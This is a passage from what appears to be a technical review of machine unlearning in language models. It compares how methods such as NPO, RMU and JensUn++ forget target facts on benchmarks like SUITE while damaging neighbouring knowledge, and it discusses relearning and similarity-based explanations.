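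| Test images | 73.7%, 69.7% | 80.7%, 80.4% |

Less aligned gradients don't guarantee less damage. The grokked network forgot more and lost almost nothing on test images, but it lost 19 points on retained training images, compared with 4 for the other network. It still finished with the higher score because it started at 100%. With Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the parameters most important for the forget set, the grokked network lost less on both retained and test images.

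Besides changing the gradients, grokking took five to six times as much training and produced networks that were more accurate before unlearning. Establishing the cause will require further work, according to the paper.

The paper's experiment with a language model is further from a causal test. The researchers trained Phi-1.5 on TOFU and compared forgetting facts the model had learned early with forgetting facts it had learned late. In most cases, forgetting the early ones was easier and did less damage to other knowledge. But both groups came from the same model, so the experiment varied what the model had to forget, not how much its representations overlapped. Facts that a model learns early may simply be easier, or more like the rest of the data.

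## Forgetting every phrasing of a fact while keeping the facts beside it

The studies of shared representations look for ways to stop an update from spreading, but an unlearning update must spread enough that the model also fails on phrasings not used in training. In Sondej and Yang's comparison, the update for "The capital of France is Paris" overlapped far more with the update for the fact about Madrid than with the update for the same fact in Portuguese. An update strong enough to make the model forget the Portuguese version would probably damage the fact about Madrid first.

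Methods that forget more of the target also tend to lose more of the knowledge they should keep. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) scores Llama-3.1-8B by the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones. NPO lowered the model's score by 22.9 points on the forget set and 15.8 on the retain set. A method with a KL penalty lowered the forget score by only 2.0 points and left the retain score about the same. Because each model has only one retain score, this comparison can't show whether the losses were on facts close to the target.

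### The questions in SUITE

Peleg and colleagues designed SUITE to measure in detail how well a model forgets target facts and keeps related ones. Its four topics are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and Britney Spears's 13-year conservatorship (a legal guardianship). Each topic has 25 facts to forget. The table shows the kinds of question, with examples from the Challenger set.

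| Kind of question | Example | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart? | Yes |
| Reverse | Which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds? | Yes |
| Indirect | How far into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur? | No |
| Semantic, tiers 0–10 | When did Challenger first fly? (tier 0) | Yes |
| Semantic, tiers 11–15 | Questions about the Apollo 11 mission (tier 14) | No |
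| Syntactic | How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to finish the 100 m? | Yes |
| Lexical | How deep is the Challenger Deep? | Yes |
| General knowledge | In what year did Julius Caesar die? | Yes |

The first three kinds of question test forgetting, and the rest test what the model keeps. A "yes" in the table means that training and testing use different questions of that kind or, for the facts to forget, different wordings.

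Each question about a target fact has 15 additional versions, ten of them paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training versions and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test versions, so a model can't pass by learning one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version gets the model to reveal it. This rule is strict because if each of 15 versions had an independent 10% chance of revealing a fact, at least one would reveal it 79% of the time. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) applied worst-case scoring to RWKU and found that the benchmark's original questions had significantly overestimated forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) also takes the worst case over paraphrases.

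The 16 semantic tiers run from other facts about the topic's central subject (tier 0) to distant topics (tier 15). For Challenger, tier 1 is the loss of the shuttle Columbia, tier 5 is Voyager 2's flyby of Uranus, and tier 10 is the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The Salem set has no tier 0. The order, which Gemini proposed and the researchers checked, is only approximate. For example, the Chernobyl disaster is in tier 3, and the Apollo 11 mission comes after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

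SUITE keeps questions that the original model can't answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gets only 11 of the 25 Challenger tier 0 questions right (44%). The tier is also a small part of the overall retain score. The category scores and totals are consistent with a test of 650 retained questions per topic, in which case forgetting all 11 answers would lower the total by only 1.7 points.

### Models that fail in both directions

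Peleg and colleagues built a reduced data set, modeled on the one in *Unlearning That Lasts*, to see what a simpler test would miss. It has only direct questions about the disaster, and its retain set comes from tiers 1 to 5. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on it with six methods, then tested the resulting models with SUITE.

PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea" while keeping its predictions on retained questions close to the original ones. JensUn++ is the same group's improved version. The middle columns give the percentage of facts the model revealed when asked each kind of question, and the last two give accuracy on retained questions.

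| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 36.0 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 0 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 16 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 12 | 24.0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 37.6 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 36.0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 32.0 |

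NPO and RMU both damaged neighboring facts without thoroughly removing the targeted ones. After NPO, the model still revealed 92% of the targeted facts in response to reverse questions, and its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle (tier 0) fell from 44% to 16%. After RMU, the model revealed every targeted fact in response to at least one question and got nothing right in tier 0.

The simpler test would have missed both problems because it includes only direct questions about the disaster and measures retention with reworded versions of the retain questions used in training. On those reworded questions, NPO's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 76.5%, because the training had taught the model answers it didn't know. On new questions from the same five tiers, accuracy fell from 36% to 20.8%. Dolgova and Stich's analysis predicts that retain training restores accuracy on the examples it uses but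 leaves related knowledge damaged.

RMU, JensUn and JensUn++, which keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, lost little or no accuracy on new questions from tiers 1 to 5. GradDiff, NPO and PDU, which train on the retained answers, lost a third or more of their accuracy on these questions. None of the six methods kept more than 16% in tier 0, which the retain set did not cover.

### The word "Challenger"

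In the simpler data set, the word "Challenger" appears only in the questions to be forgotten. Peleg and colleagues asked the models trained on that data set ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which American carmaker produces the Challenger and which letter in the word is the first to repeat.

RMU produced gibberish for all ten questions when "Challenger" was capitalized. When the researchers wrote it in lowercase, RMU gave plausible answers, though many were wrong. JensUn inserted "No" into six of its answers to the capitalized questions and two of its answers to the lowercase ones. GradDiff's answers were badly degraded with either spelling, and NPO brought up the Challenger disaster twice unprompted. PDU and JensUn++ answered fluently throughout.

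The RMU model apparently responds to a capitalized word rather than to a subject, which would explain both of its failures. It still answers reverse and indirect questions because they leave the word out, and it breaks down on questions about the shuttle's earlier flights because they include it. Hu and colleagues similarly found that adding one term from the forgotten material to an unrelated exam question lowered RMU's accuracy.

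RMU's accuracy on the full lexical set fell only from 70% to 56%, but this average understates the effect because the set covers ten phrases, of which "Challenger" is one.

### What better training data changes

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's own training questions. These add reverse questions to the forget set, and their retain set covers tier 0, shared wording and shared words. The table gives the share of facts that at least one question revealed and the average accuracy on all retained questions. The original model's average accuracy on the retained questions was 51.1%.

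| Method | Revealed: simpler data, SUITE | Retained: simpler data, SUITE |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16, 4 | 23.8, 45.2 |
| NPO | 96, 12 | 40.8, 39.8 |
| PDU | 92, 36 | 39.5, 46.8 |
| RMU | 100, 100 | 46.9, 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12, 0 | 45.7, 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4, 0 | 47.1, 50.5 |

Four of the six methods improved on both measures. RMU retained more but still revealed every fact. NPO revealed far fewer facts, but its retain score fell by a point, so the paper's statement that both measures improved for every method except RMU is slightly too strong.

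Some of the improvement in forgetting was to be expected, because the new training data include reverse questions. The data still don't include indirect questions, and forgetting improved less on those. The share of facts revealed in answers to direct or indirect questions fell from 28% to 12% for NPO, from 24% to 20% for PDU and from 80% to 68% for RMU.

Gentler training could also explain much of GradDiff's jump in retention. The researchers chose settings separately for each data set, and with SUITE, GradDiff had a learning rate ten times lower and a relatively heavier weight on the retain loss. The other methods' learning rates differed by at most a factor of two between the data sets, and JensUn improved on both measures despite a higher rate with SUITE.

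Peleg and colleagues also trained JensUn++ with one part of the retain set left out at a time. Forgetting stayed complete in every case. Leaving out the syntactic questions lowered average retention the most, but only by two points. Leaving out the lexical questions lowered it by one point, though accuracy on the lexical test rose from 62% to 68%. Peleg and colleagues suggest that the lexical questions matter little because tier 0 already contains the word "Challenger" in harmless contexts. They did not try leaving out tier 0, which is probably the most important part, since JensUn++ scored 36% there after training on SUITE and 0% after training on the simpler data.

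### The learning-rate sweep

Varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, gives the most direct measurement of the trade-off. Peleg and colleagues used ten methods to train on the Challenger questions, with three or four learning rates for each method. The table shows seven of the methods at the lowest and highest rates tried, which differ between methods.

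| Method | Lowest rate: revealed, retained | Highest rate: revealed, retained |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 40, 45.8 | 0, 39.7 |
| NPO | 44, 34.6 | 4, 29.4 |
| PDU | 100, 49.8 | 16, 40.6 |
| RMU | 96, 50.5 | 76, 18.8 |
| UNDIAL | 100, 46.0 | 68, 1.2 |
| JensUn | 96, 49.5 | 4, 47.2 |
| JensUn++ | 96, 51.1 | 0, 48.2 |

All ten methods revealed fewer facts at the highest rate than at the lowest, but they also retained less, by widely varying amounts. JensUn++ went from revealing nearly everything to revealing nothing and lost only 2.9 points of retention, while RMU lost 31.7 points and still revealed three-quarters of the facts. At the highest rate, RMU and UNDIAL scored about 23% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

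Once the learning rate is high enough to remove the target, raising it further only does damage. With GradDiff, the model already revealed nothing about the target at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, where retention was 41.4%. Doubling the rate lowered retention to 39.7%.

Other settings can improve both forgetting and retention. Raising NPO's retain weight from 0.5 to 3 increased retention from 17.8% to 39.8% and reduced the share of facts revealed from 20% to 12%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had found much the same on TOFU. So a developer has to trade forgetting against retention only once the method is well tuned.

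The researchers chose each method's final settings using these same scores, so the Challenger results probably overstate every method's performance somewhat. The other three topics are a fairer test because they weren't used for tuning.

### How JensUn++ works

Both JensUn and JensUn++ use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ with their average $m$:

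$$\text{JS}(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

On forget questions, JensUn++ trains the model toward a fixed refusal, which for Llama is "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The loss on each forget example is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed $\ln 2$. On retained questions, JensUn++ penalizes any divergence from the original model's predictions and puts half of the weight on the first token, because a wrong start usually spoils the rest of the answer.

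Three additions distinguish it from JensUn. The first is delayed refusal. Half of the time, the model is trained to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it is given the first $i$ tokens of the true answer and trained to break off and refuse, with smaller values of $i$ more likely. For a four-token answer, the probabilities of supplying one, two, three or four tokens are 24%, 12%, 8% and 6%.

The second is a balance between the two losses, $L_f$ on the forget set and $L_r$ on the retain set:

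$$L = \lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f + \lambda_r L_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\| + 10^{-5}}$$

Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's scores for the next token. Early in training, the model still matches the original on retained questions, so $g_r$ is tiny and the forget loss would dominate without $\alpha$.

The third addition pairs each retained question with a forget question of the same format, so the model can't tell them apart by their form. For example, it pairs a question about Usain Bolt's time with the Challenger question that has the same wording. Pairing helped every tested method except JensUn++ forget more. GradDiff revealed 4% of the facts with pairing and 40% without it. But GradDiff, NPO and PDU each retained 1.0 to 3.1 points less with pairing.

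Delayed refusal is the clearest case of broader forgetting with no visible loss of retention. Without it, JensUn++ revealed 48% of the Challenger facts, even though its training loss had fallen almost to zero. Adding delayed refusal reduced that share to 0%, while tier 0 accuracy stayed at 36% and average retention went from 50.6% to 50.5%.

### The loss that remains in tier 0

In the main comparison, Peleg and colleagues made three models forget all four topics, one after another or all at once. The table gives the results for JensUn++, averaged over the topics.

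| Model and order | Revealed | All retained: before, after | Tier 0: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, in sequence | 3 | 53.2, 51.6 | 44.0, 38.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, together | 8 | 53.2, 51.9 | 44.0, 36.0 |
| Ministral-3-3B, in sequence | 3 | 53.1, 50.1 | 38.7, 29.3 |
| Ministral-3-3B, together | 0 | 53.1, 51.3 | 38.7, 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, in sequence | 3 | 52.0, 51.0 | 40.0, 37.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, together | 10 | 52.0, 52.6 | 40.0, 33.3 |

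Translating the questions into French, scrambling them or framing them as role-play got the model to reveal at most two percentage points more of the facts, and almost none of its answers were gibberish. JensUn, the nearest competitor on forgetting, answered at least 70% of the forget questions with gibberish.

Tier 0 still lost more than the average in every row, even though the models had trained on other questions from that tier. The largest drop was in Ministral after it forgot the four topics together. It revealed none of the facts, but its tier 0 accuracy fell by 16 points, while its average over all retained questions fell by only 1.8. JensUn, NPO and PDU kept slightly more of tier 0 in that setting (25% to 27%), but they revealed 20% to 64% of the facts. Peleg and colleagues say that closing this gap needs further research.

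### Why SUITE and the wording study disagree

Chang and Lee found that accuracy fell most on questions that shared only their wording with the forget set, but in SUITE it fell more on questions about the shuttle itself. This table shows how much of the original accuracy each method lost after training on the simpler data, which protected neither kind of question.

| Method | Tier 0 | Tiers 6–15 | Same form only |
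|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 100% | 61% | 83% |
| NPO | 64% | 20% | 28% |
| PDU | 73% | 29% | 44% |
| RMU | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| JensUn | 100% | 9% | 33% |
| JensUn++ | 100% | 9% | 0% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define closeness differently. Chang and Lee's related questions were about other people, while Tier 0 questions are about the same shuttle as the forget set and name it. Tiers 6 to 15, which are about other subjects and were also left out of training, are more like Chang and Lee's neighbors. Questions with the same form lost more than those tiers did under four of the six methods, which agrees with Chang and Lee. This comparison is rough, because their entity neighbors were closer to the target than most of these tiers.

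The forget sets also differ. Chang and Lee's repeated the same wording for different people. The simpler Challenger set contains questions about 25 different facts, with 15 rewordings of each, but nearly every item names the shuttle. In both studies, the worst damage fell on questions that shared whatever the forget set repeated most. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that varying the wording of TOFU's forget questions reduced the damage to other authors.

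Chang and Lee also trained without a retain loss in their main comparison and tested only questions that the model could answer before unlearning. A direct test would apply one method to one model, using two forget sets about the same facts. One set would repeat the name, and the other would repeat the question form.

### Listing more of what the model should forget

A developer can also extend the forget set with more phrasings of the same facts or with more facts. Results with extra phrasings are mixed. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, training with and without paraphrases produced broadly similar forgetting on a set of lesser-known historical facts, but retention changed for some methods, particularly NPO and RMU.

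Paraphrases may help more when the model first learns the facts. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on one description of each fact with models fine-tuned on several. After unlearning, the models fine-tuned on several descriptions had an equal or better trade-off between forgetting and retention in 44 of 48 comparisons. Developers can't choose this approach for facts a model has already learned.

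*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) supports listing more facts. Its method has the model write its own forget set. It prompts the model for facts about the target as triples, such as "Harry Potter – defeated – Voldemort", and keeps those that the original model confirms. Training then alternates between lowering the probability of each attribute after the target's name and lowering the probability of whole passages that the model wrote about the target. The method refreshes the list of facts during training to include whatever the model can still recall.

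Yamashita and colleagues made models forget 30 real people, one at a time. They then tested whether the model could still fill in a person's name in a description, or an attribute after the name, using only items that the original model got right. After gradient ascent on Wikipedia text, Mistral-7B completely forgot the targets, but it named other people correctly only 9.3% of the time and gave their attributes correctly only 12.4% of the time. With the same loss on the self-written forget set, it also completely forgot the targets, but it named other people correctly 69.8% of the time and gave their attributes correctly 84.0% of the time.

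The prompts for this version elicited only 38% of the facts Mistral knew about the target. When the researchers also named the type of fact they wanted, such as place of birth, the share rose to 88%. All four models in the table forgot their targets completely.

| Model | Target facts listed | Other people: names | Other people: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 69.8% | 84.0% |
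| Mistral-7B | 88.0% | 74.2% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 49.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.1% | 66.9% | 85.7% |

Listing more facts about the target therefore spared more knowledge about other people, probably because training on the passages causes most of the damage. When Yamashita and colleagues trained Mistral on passages alone, it forgot the target but kept only 17.0% of other people's names. Training on triples alone kept 83.5% of them but left much of the knowledge about the target intact. With a fuller list, the triples can remove more of that knowledge, so the model may need less training on the passages. The more specific prompts may have produced better triples as well as more of them. The other people in this test were not chosen for their closeness to the target, so the benefit for close neighbors is unproven.

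*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) seems to conflict with Yamashita and colleagues' result. When its forget set covered less of what the model knew about a person, forgetting was weaker and neighbor scores stayed fairly stable. But that experiment let the amount of forgetting vary, whereas Yamashita and colleagues compared models that had all forgotten completely. If the models with less coverage had been trained until they forgot as much as the others, their neighbor scores might have fallen more.

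Forgetting facts from outside the target, by contrast, does more damage to nearby facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* compares forgetting 100 facts about Harry Potter's world with also forgetting every supporting fact it found, meaning any fact that could help someone infer one of the 100. With gradient ascent on Qwen3.5-27B, forgetting the supporting facts too raised the score for blocking such inferences from 0.80 to 0.96, but the share of other nearby facts on which the model gave its original answer fell from 89% to 71%. MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Forgetting only a minimum cut of the supporting facts scored 0.93 on blocking and preserved 75% of the nearby answers. On Gemma 4 31B, using NPO with a retain loss, forgetting all the supporting facts reduced the preserved share from 93% to 20%. The minimum cut kept it at 84%, but its blocking score was 0.58 instead of 1.00.

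## Whether wide coverage and over-forgetting have the same cause

An unlearning update also changes the model's answers to questions outside the forget set. The developer wants the model to fail on rewordings of the target questions, but failure on questions about neighboring entities is over-forgetting.

Sometimes only the developer's aim distinguishes wide coverage from over-forgetting. *PrivUn* trained Llama-3.2-3B on emails from the energy company Enron, then used gradient ascent to make it forget a fifth of the personal details in them. Before unlearning, the model gave 14.5% of all the details correctly when asked. Afterward it gave 0.49% of the details in the forget set and 0.43% of the others, while its MMLU score stayed the same. This would be excellent coverage for a developer who wants every personal detail gone, but severe over-forgetting for one who had to remove only that fifth.

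### The one-cause hypothesis

Results like this suggest that an update spreads to whatever the model represents similarly to the forget set, and so reaches rewordings and neighbors by the same route. Write $s(q)$ for the similarity between question $q$ and the forget set, and $t$ for the strength of unlearning, which grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. The hypothesis is that the damage to the answer is

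$$D(q) = h(s(q),\, t)$$

where $h$ rises with both similarity and strength. The formula has no term for whether $q$ is about the target. A rewording and a neighbor with the same similarity should therefore suffer equally. Three predictions follow:

1. Neighbors less similar to the forget set suffer less damage.
2. Rewordings of the target fail before neighbors do, provided that the model represents them as more similar to the forget set.
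3. Whatever extends forgetting to more rewordings also does more damage to neighbors.

### Damage falls with similarity

Rinberg and colleagues found that damage declined with distance, which fits the hypothesis but supports it only weakly, because almost any account of over-forgetting would predict more damage to close topics than to distant ones. The intervention in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* is stronger evidence, since separating biology from other subjects reduced the damage. But that experiment didn't include rewordings, so it tests only half of the hypothesis.

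The choice of similarity measure also matters. In the Enron experiment, *PrivUn* compared measures by how well they predicted the loss of details outside the forget set. After gradient ascent, this loss had a correlation of 0.73 with gradient similarity and at most 0.36 with the similarity of internal representations. The correlation with representation similarity was absent at the input layer, appeared around layer 16 and was strongest at the last hidden layer.

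Gradient similarity therefore accounts for about 53% of the variation in the loss, and representation similarity for about 13%. This gap is expected if the gradient combines the representation with the prediction error, because representation similarity then captures only one of the two. The gradient measure also had the advantage of being an inner product, which grows with the length of the gradients as well as their alignment, whereas the representation measure was a cosine, which depends only on alignment.

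If similarity is defined by gradients, the hypothesis is true almost by definition for a single small step, because the inner product of the gradients gives the damage directly. The hypothesis is informative only over a long run of unlearning, where similarity measured at the start may no longer describe the model.

### Rewordings do not always fail first

In Peleg and colleagues' tests of NPO on the Challenger disaster, rewordings of the direct questions did fail before questions about neighboring facts. The share of facts the model revealed in answer to direct questions fell by 83%, and its accuracy on other facts about the shuttle fell by 64%. But the share it revealed in answer to reverse questions fell by only 8%.

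SUITE's strict scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but the three kinds of question are still hard to place on a single scale of similarity to the forget set. A reverse question is about the fact the model should forget, yet unlearning damaged the model's answers to it much less than its answers to a question about the shuttle's first flight. On a single scale, the model would have to treat the first flight as closer to the forget set than the target fact asked in reverse.

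Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" can't name A when asked about B. They trained models with objectives that reduce the problem, but found little evidence that the models used a single representation of each fact for both directions. Their measurements fit a model that stores the two directions as separate entries. If a model stores the Challenger facts that way, removing one entry could leave the other usable.

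A rewording that states a fact in the same direction can also be further from the original prompt than a prompt about a neighboring entity. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) examined editing methods that store new facts outside the model and leave its parameters unchanged. These methods use the new answer when a prompt's representation falls within a set distance of a stored edit. For an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", the prompt "The twin city of Portsmouth is" was often closer than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". If the set distance is small, the methods miss rewordings of the edited fact, and if it is large, they change answers about other cities.

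Rizwan and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to transform the representations so that rewordings of an edit moved closer to it and prompts with similar words but different meanings moved away. The original representations must therefore contain enough information to distinguish the two, even though the distances between them depend mostly on wording. This result concerns editing rather than unlearning, but Sondej and Yang's comparison of a sentence about Paris with its translations suggests the same.

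### An example with wording and subject

Two kinds of similarity can produce these patterns together. Suppose a model has to forget Rowling's date of birth, and its forget set contains only the question "When was Rowling born?" Let the update's effect on another question be the sum of two invented numbers: 0.7 if the question has the same wording and 0.3 if it names the same subject.

Suppose the developer instead trains on four different wordings of the question, each with a quarter of the weight. All four name Rowling, so the part for the subject stays at 0.3, but the part for each wording falls to $0.7/4 = 0.175$.

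| Question | What it shares | Effect, one wording | Effect, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Rowling born? (in the forget set) | Wording and subject | 1.0 | 0.475 |
| When was Mandela born? | Wording | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| A new rewording about Rowling's birth | Subject | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Which school did Rowling attend? | Subject | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Which author's birthday is July 31, 1965? | Neither | 0 | 0 |

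When unlearning uses only one wording of the target question, it damages recall of Mandela's date of birth more than it affects answers to a new rewording of the target. Chang and Lee likewise found heavy damage among questions that share only their form. The reverse question in the last row is unaffected because it neither repeats the wording nor names Rowling, while the question about Rowling's school is damaged because it names her. The Challenger results were similar, in that the model could still answer reverse questions but lost other facts about the shuttle.

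With four wordings, training affects the new rewording more than Mandela's date of birth. Training about twice as long would bring the effect on the forget-set question back to 1.0. The effect on the new rewording would then be 0.63, up from 0.3 with one wording, and the effect on Mandela's date of birth would be 0.37, down from 0.7. Using four wordings therefore widens coverage and reduces the damage to one kind of neighbor, although all the effects still spread through overlap with the forget set.

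However, the effect on Rowling's school would also rise to 0.63, because the model's two features don't distinguish a rewording of the target fact from any other question about Rowling. Varied wording should therefore protect facts about other people but do more damage to other facts about the target. Separating Rowling's date of birth from other facts about her would take a third feature specific to that date, or training that preserves the other facts.

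### When more coverage does more damage

Stronger unlearning increases both coverage and over-forgetting, as Peleg and colleagues showed by sweeping the learning rate. In the Rowling example, a longer run multiplies every number in a column by about the same factor.

Other changes extended coverage without adding damage, such as delayed refusal in JensUn++ and, for most methods, SUITE's better training data. But these runs also included training on retained questions, which may have repaired damage from the extra coverage.

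Varying the forget set's wording is a cleaner test because it changes the direction of the update. Yoon and colleagues' varied TOFU questions preserved the model's knowledge of other authors and also made the forgetting more thorough. Given the stock phrasing that comes before a name, the model trained on varied questions completed 30% of the forgotten names after 25 steps and none later, compared with about 90% after training on the original questions.

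So the prediction that more coverage brings more damage holds when an update's strength changes, but not when its direction changes. This rules out the hypothesis that a question's fixed similarity to the target alone determines how much the update affects it. One mechanism could still cause both coverage and damage by acting through several kinds of similarity, with the forget set determining how much each kind counts.

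### Relearning from harmless text

A model that has unlearned something may start giving the forgotten answers again after further training on harmless text that doesn't contain them. This is called benign relearning, and it tests the link between target and neighbor in the opposite direction. By the inner-product argument, a small training step that strengthens the answer to a neighbor question should help the target about as much as an equal step against the target would harm the neighbor. If overlap causes both effects, the text that best restores the target should resemble the neighbors that unlearning damages most.

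Hu and colleagues concluded from BLUR that training on text about a related topic restores the most forgotten knowledge. Yoon and colleagues point out that the models in that comparison were also trained for more steps on the related texts. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage mostly disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to similar syntax, but the filler scores 0.182 and the passages 0.189 on their character-based similarity measure, which probably reflects how much any two texts have in common. Recovery from filler suggests that some of the forgetting was so shallow that almost any training would undo it.

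In their main experiment, they had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten authors from TOFU, then tried to restore the authors' full names with one of two sets of questions. One set asked for other details about the same ten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in wording similar to the target questions. Neither set restored any names in a model that had never learned about the ten authors, so neither revealed the answers.

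Under all three unlearning methods tested, training on the questions with similar wording restored far more than training on the questions about the same authors. In one comparison, 23 training steps on the similarly worded questions brought back 80% of the names, while 23 steps on the questions about the same authors brought back none. A test on Harry Potter gave a similar result, with questions about other fictional worlds, worded like the forgotten ones, restoring the answers well. Passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained answers to half of the test questions.

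These results match the damage that Chang and Lee measured. The questions that the model answers much worse after unlearning the target are also the ones that best restore the target when relearned, as expected if the same overlap causes both effects. But relearning partly restored the model's ability to begin an answer with the usual phrasing. Given that phrasing, the model could already supply most of the names, so the overlap may involve the form of the answer more than the facts.

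The comparison between wording and topic is also flawed because the question sets differ in what they ask for. The target questions and the questions about other authors both describe an author and ask for the name, while the questions about the same authors give the name and ask for something else. The reversal curse alone could make the same-author questions poor at restoring names, whatever their wording. In the Harry Potter test, the useful set consisted of questions and answers while the other was prose, so practice in answering questions may explain some of the difference. A fairer test would include questions that ask for other authors' names in unfamiliar wording.

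### Well-connected facts

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, first posted in October 2025, looks at connections within the target. The researchers drew a network of the characters, places and events in the Harry Potter books, linking those that occur together, and a similar network for US senators from 2000 to 2010. They scored each prompt $x$ by the entities it names:

$$E(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}$$

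Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions entity $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest entity in a chosen central group. A prompt that names three central characters once each scores 3, while one that names a single character two links away scores 0.72. The score therefore depends heavily on how many names a prompt contains.

The correlation between this score and recall was positive before unlearning and negative after gradient ascent with a KL penalty. After WHP, which retrains the model to continue text about the target in generic ways, the correlation stayed positive but weakened to between 0.16 and 0.33.

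The change of sign is consistent with the one-cause hypothesis. A fact that overlaps with many others in the forget set receives part of the update meant for each of them, so it should lose more. If, for example, gradient ascent lowers recall from 60% to 20% for well-connected facts and from 30% to 25% for isolated ones, the correlation turns negative. If WHP lowers the same figures to 45% and 28%, the correlation weakens but stays positive. The two algorithms may therefore differ only in how strongly they act on connected facts. WHP could also weaken the correlation by suppressing every answer equally.

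As evidence of causation, the paper reports an experiment in which the researchers rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities and asked the models again. Raising the score increased factual answers from 11% to 69% under WHP and reduced them from 13% to 4% under gradient ascent. But the rewriting changed more than the connections. In one case, "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle" became a sentence naming the spell, two friends, a house and the battle, which supplied facts that a model could simply repeat. The language models that graded the answers were instructed to judge only how much of a response was verifiable, and their instructions didn't include the original question or the correct answer.

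Another result in the paper goes against the negative correlation between score and recall. Prompts rewritten to appeal to authority had the highest average score of any style, but after gradient ascent they drew more factual answers than the plain prompts in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The correlation held among prompts of the same style, but the score doesn't predict recall well across styles.

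The researchers also trained statistical predictors of which prompts would get factual answers. The best reached an AUC of 0.834 on prompts held out from training. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random prompt that got a factual answer above a random one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The best predictor used the prompt's score and style, the subject, the size of the language model and the unlearning algorithm. A third of the answers came from language models that had not unlearned anything, which made the task easier than predicting what survives unlearning. A simpler predictor trained on one subject and tested on the other reached only 0.65 to 0.69.

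Network measures closely related to the score reached only about 0.51 when used alone, perhaps partly because the data mixed conditions in which high scores helped with conditions in which they hurt. The study gives some support to the idea that overlap spreads forgetting within a target. But it included no questions about neighbors, only a check that general ability stayed at 93–95% of its original level, so it can't show that the same overlap damages facts outside the target.

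### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies compares rewordings and neighbors that the same model represents as equally similar to the forget set. A direct test would do so in four steps:

1. Collect rewordings of the target facts, including translations and reverse questions, along with questions about neighbors. Keep those that the model answers correctly with about the same confidence.
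2. Measure how similar each question's gradient and representation are to those of the forget set.
3. Pair each rewording with a neighbor question of equal similarity.
4. Unlearn the target without a retain loss, and compare the damage within each pair at several stages.

A retain loss would spoil the comparison because it protects neighbors but not rewordings. The researchers could then fit

$$D(q) = c\,s(q) + d\,r(q)$$

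where $r(q)$ is 1 for a rewording and 0 for a neighbor. If one cause explains both effects, $d$ should be close to zero. A clearly positive $d$ would mean that unlearning reaches the target fact by some route that the similarity measure misses, and developers might then be able to strengthen that route without harming neighbors. Fitting the equation once with gradients and once with representations would also show which measure leaves less unexplained.

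Suitable pairs seem to exist. In Sondej and Yang's measurements, the update for the English sentence about Paris overlapped even less with its Portuguese translation than with English sentences about what substances contain. The hypothesis predicts that forgetting the English sentence would have little effect on any of these, and slightly less on the Portuguese one. It also predicts that an English rewording with a high overlap, equal to that of the sentence about Madrid, would fail at about the same stage as the fact about Madrid.

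## Methods that protect the neighbors

Developers can protect neighbors by training on retained examples close to the target or by restricting the update. Either approach should protect the examples it uses, but it is less clear whether it also protects neighbors the developer left out.

### Training on people linked to the target

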